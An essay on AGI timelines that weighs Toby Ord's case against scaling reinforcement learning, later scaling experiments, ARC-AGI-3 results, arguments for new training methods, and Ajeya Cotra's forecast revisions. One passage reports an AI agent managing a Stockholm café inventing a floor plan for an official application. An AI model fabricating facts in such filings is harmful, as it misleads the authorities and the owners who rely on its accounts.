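The larger models of 2026 suggest that pretraining hadn't stalled. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin discusses Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which made about six months' worth of progress in three months on the company's internal capability index. The model was rumoured to have around five times as many weights as Anthropic's previous Opus models. Anthropic kept improving Mythos over the next two months, but progress returned to its earlier rate, even though the company's staff were using the model in their research. Wiblin thinks a single jump from a bigger model explains this better than a lasting acceleration, and he expects another jump whenever a company can afford a new largest model, perhaps every year or two.

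Two data points two months apart are weak evidence, as Wiblin acknowledges, though METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests that something longer-lasting was also happening. Either way, the Mythos jump and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 don't fit the view that pretraining had stopped yielding gains by 2025.

### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

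In October 2025, pretraining seemed to have stalled, and most visible progress was coming from reasoning models, which companies make by adding reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this source of progress would soon become too expensive.

Ord began with two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. In one, giving o1 100 times more compute to think about each question raises its score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raises the score from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

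Results from later models were roughly consistent with this. Across o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised AIME scores from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 could match o3 by using about three times as many tokens. On tests of software repair and science questions, o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which fits the pattern if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

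Ord thinks reinforcement learning helped mostly by teaching models to use much longer reasoning well. When an ordinary model was first turned into a reasoning model, the training somewhat improved answers of a fixed length, but reasoning for about 30 times longer improved them far more. The training added only around 1% to the cost of building the model, while the longer reasoning multiplied the cost of every answer.

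Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match one GPT generation, a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Estimates from the researcher Andy Jones and from Epoch AI suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in thinking. Doubling those three orders of magnitude gives six, so matching one generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord attributes this to how little information the training provides. A model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, so it gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as it would from next-token prediction.

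These increases had been affordable only because companies started from almost nothing. This table shows the total training bill as reinforcement learning grows and pretraining stays the same:

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training bill (pretraining = 1) | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
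| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, which seemed to add very little to total training compute. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that this model had reached the third row. By Ord's estimate, the industry had by then increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million (500,000 by the table's arithmetic). To take that step, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips it used to train Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 chips, and use as much electricity as the world does in five years.

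Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5. After that, companies could still make progress by letting models think longer, but this would add to the cost of every use. Ord concluded that compute would drive less progress than people had assumed, and that AI timelines should lengthen.

### What the experiments found

Ord was reading slopes off a few published charts. A week earlier, researchers mostly working at Meta had released the first large set of controlled experiments. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time training models on maths problems with checkable answers, and measured how often the models solved 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

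R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate before. A is the rate the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The researchers tested the formula by predicting the later part of a run from the earlier part. For a small model with 8 billion weights, they fitted the formula to the first 50,000 chip-hours and predicted up to 100,000, and the actual results stayed close to the prediction. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 chip-hours and predicted up to 45,000.

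In the group's best recipe, B was about 2, so going from 20% to 80% of the available gain takes only four times as much compute, since (4/0.25)^(1/2) = 4. This is far below Ord's factor of 10,000, but it describes only the progress of one small model on problems like those it was trained on. The curve also flattens. At ten times the compute needed to reach the midpoint, the model has 99% of the available gain, and the company has to raise that maximum before more training is worth paying for.

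Several changes did raise the ceiling. In one recipe, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final score. A larger model reached a much higher ceiling, and beat the small model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. If bigger models learn more from the same practice, a company that scales both pretraining and reinforcement learning will do better than Ord's calculation for reinforcement learning alone suggests. In experiments with chess models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that more pretraining kept improving the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

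These curves are much less useful to a forecaster than the pretraining laws. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* explains that researchers fit each curve to a particular starting model to predict how that model's training will end. A curve fitted to this year's model therefore doesn't give the ceiling for next year's. Khatri and colleagues leave laws covering model size, pretraining and data to future work.

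Companies working at a larger scale have since reported steadier gains. Microsoft's scores rose log-linearly over many thousands of training steps, meaning that each tenfold increase in steps added about the same number of points. Meta found the same pattern on its training problems, and smooth improvement on tasks the model hadn't practised. These results support the log-linear shape in Ord's charts, but they don't show whether the slope is still as shallow.

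Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, help to reconcile the two shapes by showing mathematically that a straight line and an S-curve can both approximate the same training process over a limited range. When they fitted each to early training and predicted later results, the accuracy depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. A company in the middle of an S-curve could easily believe that its progress will continue in a straight line.

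Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied reinforcement learning outside language models, in two computer games. They rated their agents with Elo scores, the system chess uses, and found that each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of its opponent would win about four times out of five. A formula fitted on small runs still worked for runs 100 times larger. In the second game, though, the best model size at first shrank as compute grew, apparently because learning one skill interfered with learning others. The group concludes that not every task has a scaling law, which counts against expecting reinforcement learning to improve smoothly across everything a worker does.

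### How Ord's premises have held up

Ord was right that reasoning models benefit largely from longer reasoning. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts this and adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that no amount of extra thinking made possible before. Those tasks usually need more steps, so they cost more to run. Microsoft's training also fits this description. It first limited the model to about 8,000 tokens per answer, then doubled the limit repeatedly until it reached 128,000.

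The cost of longer reasoning has been less of a burden than Ord expected. OpenAI's o4-mini needed around 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the FrontierMath problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed around 5 million to do the same that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Overall, it roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when AI first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that small, cheap models tend to look better on benchmarks than in use, so the real fall may be slower. Reasoning also needn't always get longer. When Meta penalised its model for thinking time, the model learned after a while to solve some problems with far fewer tokens.

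The factor of 10,000 is the weakest of Ord's numbers, because OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the axes of its charts and scaling results often depend on details that outsiders don't know. Epoch AI also notes that Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older standard method, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was about 1% of the cost.

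Ord's narrower claim, that a company can't get another GPT-sized step soon just by doing more reinforcement learning, would hold even if the slope were twice what he measured. Matching 100 times more thinking would then take 100 times more reinforcement learning, and a GPT generation's worth of progress would take a thousandfold increase instead of a millionfold one. If a company started with equal compute on both training stages, the thousandfold increase would still multiply its total training compute by about 500, which is nearly five years of growth at 3.6-fold a year.

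The forecast has held up less well. Time horizons on METR's tasks have grown several-fold since GPT-5, which came out two months before Ord's paper. Wiblin reports that Epoch AI's capability index has risen two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and that the faster trend was continuing in mid-2026. Anthropic's modest reported compute totals for its 2026 models also suggest that these gains didn't require the enormous bills in Ord's table.

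Ord's argument assumed that pretraining had stalled and that companies would keep using roughly the same reinforcement learning methods. Both turned out to be wrong, or at least too strong. The argument might matter more in the 2030s, if spending on chips levels off and algorithms improve more slowly. Until then, Ord's result is better evidence about the cost of one part of training than about when AGI will arrive.

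### Does checkable practice help with messy work?

A company can pay for more practice only where it has tasks for a model to practise on and a way to grade them. Microsoft, for example, drops science and mathematics questions without a checkable answer, and it either turns proofs into short-answer questions or drops them. For software, it started with 102 million proposed code changes from GitHub and kept the 4.87 million that the project had accepted, that touched fewer than 15 files, that included tests and that were linked to a reported problem. It also had to deal with tasks whose description was no better than "fix things". Many people get instructions like that at work, but they make poor training tasks because the model has to guess what the tests check for.

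For this training to produce AGI, skills learned on tidy tasks have to carry over to untidy ones. Cheng and colleagues tested transfer on a small scale by training two open models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many tests in other subjects, one model improved where the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems for one of the models improved its coding, but its other results remained mixed.

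Their explanation is that this kind of training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. Suppose a model tries strategy X on half of one kind of problem, Y on 30% and Z on 20%, and only X and Y worked on similar problems in training. In the idealised version of their theory, the model drops Z and keeps X and Y in the old proportions. Its chance of using Y rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8), so it gets better at new problems that need Y, but it now always fails on those that need Z. In the actual models, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original, so the training can make rare approaches common.

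These were small models trained for only 200 steps, so the result shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure what happens at the frontier. Microsoft found more encouraging transfer at a much larger scale. Adding maths, science and competitive programming problems improved its model's multi-step software engineering and tool use. Practice on those longer tasks neither helped nor hurt its performance on the science problems. But nearly all of these skills are easy to check, so the findings don't show transfer to work that is hard to check.

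The best evidence for that comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high reasoning effort, and about 21% for both its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of this work can't be checked by running automated tests, so a sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only on checkable tasks.

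It doesn't show that checkable practice caused the improvement. Fable 5.2 may have benefited from better pretraining or longer reasoning, and companies also train directly on work that only a judge can grade. Microsoft, for instance, uses other AI models to score how well its model interprets a task and how helpful it is. The cause may not matter much to someone forecasting what the current method can do at larger scale, because that method includes all of these, but it matters more to someone who expects progress to slow where good graders are scarce.

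Freelance projects also come with a client's instructions and a finished product at the end. Wiblin is more worried about work where nobody has set out the task and the consequences of a decision take months to appear, and describes several attempts to test it:

| Test | What the AI does | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-defined tasks from 44 professions | AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
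| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier; a good human could make over $60,000 |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files | Fable completed everything in about 3% of tasks |
| Andon Labs café, Stockholm | Manages a real café and its two baristas | The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
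| Andon Labs shop, San Francisco | Manages a real shop | The bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

AI does worse on tests that more closely resemble running a business. In September 2025, the best models beat GDPval's human experts, who had at least 14 years' experience, only about 40% of the time, so progress on well-defined professional tasks has been very fast (though human graders might be less generous than AI ones). The AI managing the café found an electricity supplier and hired staff, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and it invented a floor plan for an official application. The AI managing the shop handled daily operations but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. Many new cafés run by people also lose money, and San Francisco rents are high, so the bank balances alone don't show how far the AIs were behind human managers.

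Wiblin thinks AI is clearly getting better at messy work but can't tell whether the gap with its performance on clean work is closing. The two kinds of task have no common scale, so it isn't obvious how to compare a 20% improvement at one with a 10% improvement at the other. The Remote Labor Index result came four months after the episode and is a reason to expect faster progress than the shops suggest. But it covers only the first difficulty with messy work, that a computer can't grade the product. Nobody has a comparable trend for the second, deciding what to do when feedback takes months.

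### What companies don't publish

Ideally, a forecaster would know how much compute each company uses for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, and how much each type of training adds to the finished model. The companies keep most of this confidential, so forecasters have to rely on a few public facts.

The clearest figure for reinforcement learning comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Khatri and colleagues report that it trained its R1-Zero model with 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute it had used for pretraining. DeepSeek could therefore have increased reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it matched pretraining, which would have nearly doubled its total compute. However, R1-Zero is from early 2025, and they say that OpenAI increased its own reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

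Microsoft's report gives enough detail to estimate how much compute pretraining used. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active weight per token, according to a rule of thumb that Zheng and colleagues describe. With 35 billion active weights and 33.6 trillion tokens, that comes to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the 10^26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Anthropic's figure covers all the training stages together, so it doesn't show how the company divided compute between them. OpenAI's published losses describe the quality of its pretraining, but not how much compute it used. For other models, outsiders rely on prices, since a larger model usually costs more to run, and on rumours like the one about Mythos's size.

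This makes it hard to predict how long a burst of progress will last. A company can raise reinforcement learning from a tenth of its training budget to half only once, but it can scale up pretraining again when it gets more chips. Outsiders usually see only benchmark scores, which could rise by the same amount in either case.

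## Arguments that early AGI needs a new training method

Some arguments for later dates start from something people can do and today's models can't, and conclude that more of the same training won't give models that ability. These arguments don't depend on how much compute companies put into each stage of training. About three quarters of the researchers in the AAAI's 2025 survey doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI, but the survey question didn't cover what was missing. Dwarkesh Patel, Steven Byrnes and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen have each given a different, detailed answer, and the answers imply different training methods.

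### Learning on the job

Writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025), Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argues for continual learning. His premise is that people are useful at work mainly because they improve with practice. After six months, for example, a video editor knows what the employer likes, what the audience responds to and which mistakes to avoid.

Current models don't improve this way. A user can write better instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing notes for the next. Models learn a user's preferences during a long session but forget them when it ends. Software can condense a session into a summary, but Patel has seen a coding agent undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

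Companies also can't train every skill in advance, because most jobs consist of small tasks that vary between workplaces and from day to day. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI company could easily train a model to do this, but it wouldn't be worth training one for a single laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then again for that laboratory's next small task.

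Patel also notes that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this spending would be pointless if AI that learns like a person were close, because that AI could learn Excel by itself. If such AI isn't close, he argues, AGI isn't either.

The companies might have other reasons to pay, though. Browser skills bring in revenue this year, and it is cheaper to teach a skill once and copy it than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts that copying is cheaper for common tools. The companies might also be building an AI researcher that will solve continual learning. Patel finds this "super implausible", since the researcher would lack a child's basic learning ability. One *AI 2027* author replied under the essay that the AI would only need to speed up ordinary research, not solve the problem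 alone. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, and AI takes over nearly all coding within a few years, the remaining 5 to 15 years might shrink to 1 to 3.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks the gap between how people and AI models learn is one of degree. People seem to learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also doubts that weak on-the-job learning is what limits AI on most tasks. In mid-2025, coding agents did worse than people who had three hours for a job, and three hours leaves little time to learn from experience.

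Patel's argument implies that early AGI will come from the extended current method, but not that it is very distant. In June 2025 he saw a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would be able to learn white-collar work as easily as a person can. In December he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, and that he expected AGI within a decade or two.

### An undiscovered learning algorithm

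Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doesn't think adding to today's models will be enough to reach AGI. His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and is repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with that design have invented farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

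Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing. This gives them a lot of ability quickly, but the gains run out near the limit of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person, but little more to go far beyond it.

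Byrnes draws unusual conclusions from this about how AGI would arrive. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed and even train it. He thinks early versions would look useless next to language models. Once the new method did something impressive, he would expect superintelligence to take zero to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years. He says *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. In his view, a small group could reach superintelligence first, and tens of thousands of people or organisations could soon follow.

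This is the clearest case for a new method, but Byrnes says he won't argue for its central premise, his belief that language models will never scale to superintelligence. The compute estimate is also very uncertain. Greenblatt puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, while Cotra's lifetime anchor started from 10^27, over 3,000 times more. Critics add that neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm for a long time, and that several very different alternatives to the transformer (the network design behind language models) match it without doing much better. Something other than the algorithm may therefore be limiting performance.

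Cheaper computation has made Byrnes's scenario more plausible. Using Greenblatt's figure, a training run with a lifetime's worth of computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, which many laboratories and start-ups can afford. If finding the missing algorithm requires experiments on that scale, people have only recently been able to run them. Byrnes has usually estimated 5 to 25 years.

### Originating ideas

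In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a very capable mind needs many algorithmic ideas. He says evolution found them through an enormous search that tested designs over whole lifetimes, while human researchers have found only a few. He thinks the performance of current systems is weak evidence that those few are enough, since the systems do badly on truly novel tasks, need far more data than people, and do much less with their knowledge than a person could.

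Benson-Tilsen's main distinction is between copying an idea and originating one. A child mostly works out what a chair is before learning the word for it, and so originates the idea even though billions of people already have it. He thinks language models don't learn this way and that AGI requires a system that does. This implies a new method, probably one that combines several discoveries, which he doesn't name. He concludes only that AGI within ten years isn't extremely likely.

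Demski replies that AI companies changed their training method twice in four years, and each change removed a limit. Pretraining alone could reach roughly the quality of text that people write in large amounts. Training on human preferences could reach the quality that people can recognise, even if they couldn't produce it. Training on checkable tasks could reach any level that a computer can grade. A participant at a live event objected that models will always have another unnoticed flaw. Demski answered that capability researchers can keep trying until they fix each one. AI may also start to help fix flaws before it matches people at everything.

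Demski agreed, however, that models did badly on novel work. When asked to prove a new theorem, they tended to produce plausible arguments that assumed the conclusion, and each new version made the error harder to spot.

Mathematical results from 2026 have made that evidence out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A computer has checked every step, which would have caught a circular proof. Byrnes had used the same hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved despite large rewards, and had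 predicted that language models would remain research tools, comparable to a software library.

Mathematics therefore no longer supports the premise that current systems fail on novel tasks. But Alpöge guided the approach, so some of the important ideas may be human. Proving a conjecture is also different from thinking of one worth proving, and proofs suit training that relies on automatic checking. The results don't show how much data the models needed, or whether a general mind requires ideas nobody has had yet.

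### A test of learning in unfamiliar settings

ARC-AGI-3 tests some of these claims more directly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It puts an AI agent into small turn-based games without instructions, and to win, the agent must work out what its actions do and what the goal is. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation predicted that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. Chollet said in advance that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

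People with no preparation solved all 135 games. The best of four frontier models scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out, the score depends on how many actions the agent takes when it sees a game for the first time, which includes both exploring and carrying out a plan. For each level, the score is roughly

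(human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. The foundation planned to stop agents at five times the human count, so any solved level would earn at least 4%. The March models scored below 1% in total, so they left the great majority of levels unsolved. The squaring also makes later progress look more sudden, because an agent that improves from three times the human count to matching it goes from 11% to 100%.

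| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four frontier models | March 2026 | 0.37% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |

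Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, report their November scores on the standard setup. ARC Prize (2026) lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the setup, but that score can't be from the standard one.

On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The setup affects scores more than reasoning effort does. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score on the standard setup, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

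The usual complaint that an adapted setup inflates the result is correct for setups built for a particular game. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made setup and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's settings weren't specific to these games, and that Chollet accepted them as fair because any customer can use them. Discarding a model's reasoning after every move is arguably less realistic than keeping it, since human players remember why they made their last move.

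The new capabilities seem to have come from the current method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which are all familiar. The scores also depend strongly on the size of the model. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, and its smaller Haiku 5.5, which ARC Prize listed nine days later, scored 2.8%. But OpenAI doesn't publish enough detail to rule out an important new technique.

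Chollet expected models to saturate the test in about a year but says it took about half that, in a comment that the user mvkel quoted on Hacker News. In February he also warned that scores would rise fast if companies targeted the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar games. The games are also closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize doesn't consider a perfect score proof of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

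The results count most against the view that models can't handle settings unlike their training data. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so the old finding that models learn less than people from each experience no longer holds within a short game. It still holds for training, which uses far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The results weaken Patel's argument less, because it concerns what a model remembers after the session.

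### Where continual learning stands

The closest tests of learning over months are a café and a shop that AI agents managed, and both lost money. Companies still usually freeze a model's weights at release and compensate in other ways.

Notes and summaries are the simplest substitute. In 2025, Patel doubted that a text summary could preserve what a worker knows in fields other than software engineering. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that summaries and retained reasoning work well for the length of a game, which is much more than he seemed to expect. But an employee has far more to remember from the first six months of a job.

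Companies also retrain their models often. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, gaps of 12 and 10 weeks. General lessons from use can enter the weights at that pace. Lessons about one customer's way of working usually can't, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model, which would have to learn them again with each new version. Frequent new versions still provide much of the benefit of learning after release, using methods that already work. This may be why companies have put less effort into such learning than its importance would suggest.

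The *AI 2027* author who replied to Patel describes a third substitute, in which thousands of AI agents notice a skill they lack, build practice environments for it and train on them. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but it could still learn faster because tens of thousands of copies would be gathering data. This works only for activities that many copies can try at once, and the author gives war as an example of one they can't.

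Lasting learning from a few examples is the harder research problem. Demski is encouraged by the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. With design changes and repeated passes over the data, these models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This shows that today's kind of network can use data much more efficiently, though GPT-2 was weak by current standards.

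*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six unsolved problems, including continual learning, planning and generalisation, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. The ARC-AGI-3 scores make this claim hard to defend for planning and generalisation. It is closer to the truth for continual learning, which Hassabis also still counts as unsolved.

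Patel expected that in 2026 a company would release something it called continual learning, and that rivals would copy and improve it. He compares it to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and later models kept improving. If he is right, progress will be visible years before AI learns as well as a person. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it can learn that well. A human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and companies were about to use 10^27 for one training run. If AI could learn as much as a person does from a similar amount of computation, such a run would amount to over 3,000 lifetimes of experience, and the resulting AI would be far beyond human level.

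### From a missing idea to a late date

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander questions the common inference that AGI is decades away if today's method isn't enough. He argues that the delay depends on how big the missing idea is. AGI will very likely use a neural network, since the human brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Even sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus tend to think the field went wrong at language models, which are quite recent.

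Alexander lists the main discoveries that led to current models:

| Discovery | Date | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 43 |
| The transformer and language models | 2017 | 7 |
| Training on human feedback, chatbots | 2022 | 5 |
| Reasoning before answering | 2024 | 2 |

The shrinking gaps are weak evidence that the next discovery is close. Alexander chose the items in hindsight because they led to today's models, and people remember recent steps in more detail than old ones. Adding the 1986 work that popularised backpropagation, the method for adjusting a network's weights, would split the 43-year gap into 19 and 24. The recent items also seem smaller than the early ones, since teaching a language model to reason before it answers is a less radical change than inventing the transformer. There are only four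 gaps, and if the pattern were reliable, another item should have followed by about 2025.

Alexander doesn't rely on the gaps. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Applied here, if nobody has matched the transformer in *a* years, the chance of a discovery that large within the next *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures in this table, and the same formula gives the rest:

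| Size of the missing idea | 10% chance within | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer (9 years old) | 1 year | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| As big as deep learning (16 years old) | 2 years | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |

Switching from the first row to the second delays the 10% date by about a year, the median by seven and the 90% date by 63. Needing a bigger idea therefore delays the late end of the forecast much more than the early end. Alexander notes that three to five years is about as long as many people expect AGI to take with language models alone.

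These estimates cover only the wait for a discovery, and training an AGI with it would take longer. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, though Alexander attributes most of that gap to scaling, and companies now own the chips. He also thinks Lindy's Law overestimates the wait because the number of researchers has grown so fast. A more serious problem is that the next idea as big as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs.

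Benson-Tilsen's version of the argument, in which AGI needs several new ideas, is harder to answer this way. Suppose big ideas arrive at random, on average one every 4.7 years, as on Alexander's list since 2010. If AGI needs one more, there is a 10% chance of having it within six months and a 90% chance within 11 years. If it needs three, each found only after the last, there is a 10% chance of having them all within 5 years and a 90% chance within 25, and the median wait rises from 3 years to about 12. The rate comes from the same hand-picked list, so only the comparison between the two cases is informative. It suggests that the earliest dates are unlikely if several ideas are missing, whereas a single missing idea mostly makes the date uncertain.

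Yudkowsky objected to biological anchors on the grounds that an extra route to AGI can only bring the date forward, and the same point applies here. Suppose someone gives today's method a 30% chance of reaching AGI by 2035 and a new method an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. If that person then decides that today's method can't work, the chance falls to 20%. Their forecast moves later despite Yudkowsky's point, but it should still count the new method, whose 20% chance could rise if language models help researchers look for it.

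The amount of warning would depend on the new method. Patel expects an early, flawed version of continual learning that companies improve over years, so forecasters could revise their dates as it got better. Byrnes expects at most two years between the first impressive results and superintelligence, and the METR time horizons and revenue figures that forecasters now follow would give no warning, because they measure a different kind of system. In his view, a median forecast in the 2040s could still be justified the year before AGI arrives.

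## How forecasters revised their dates as training methods changed

A few forecasters have published dates often enough to show how they reacted to new information about how companies train models. Their records run from 2018 to November 2026 and usually include a reason for each change, but the reasons aren't fully reliable. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland says he has forgotten why two of the revisions happened. People who do remember tend to list several causes at once.

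### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

When Ajeya Cotra finished the biological anchors report in 2020, its median of about 2050 for transformative AI was close to Cotra's own view. In 2022 Cotra published a new personal forecast, with a median of about 2040:

| Chance of transformative AI | Date in the 2020 forecast | Date in the 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
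| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra expected these numbers to be volatile. When a reader objected that a 10% chance by 2026 left only 5% for the next four years, Cotra agreed that the early figure looked a bit high.

The main reason for the revision was that Cotra's view of what a transformative model has to do had changed. Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers would soon develop the remaining abilities. For example, if people needed ten years to train an AI scientist, AI developers that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year.

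This lower bar also implied a training method that needed less compute. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person, and that training this ability would require practice on whole learning episodes, each of which might take a person hours or longer. A model that mostly writes code similar to its training data doesn't need that ability, so Cotra gave more weight to training with quick feedback. In the 2020 report, such training needed roughly 300 times less compute than medium-horizon training.

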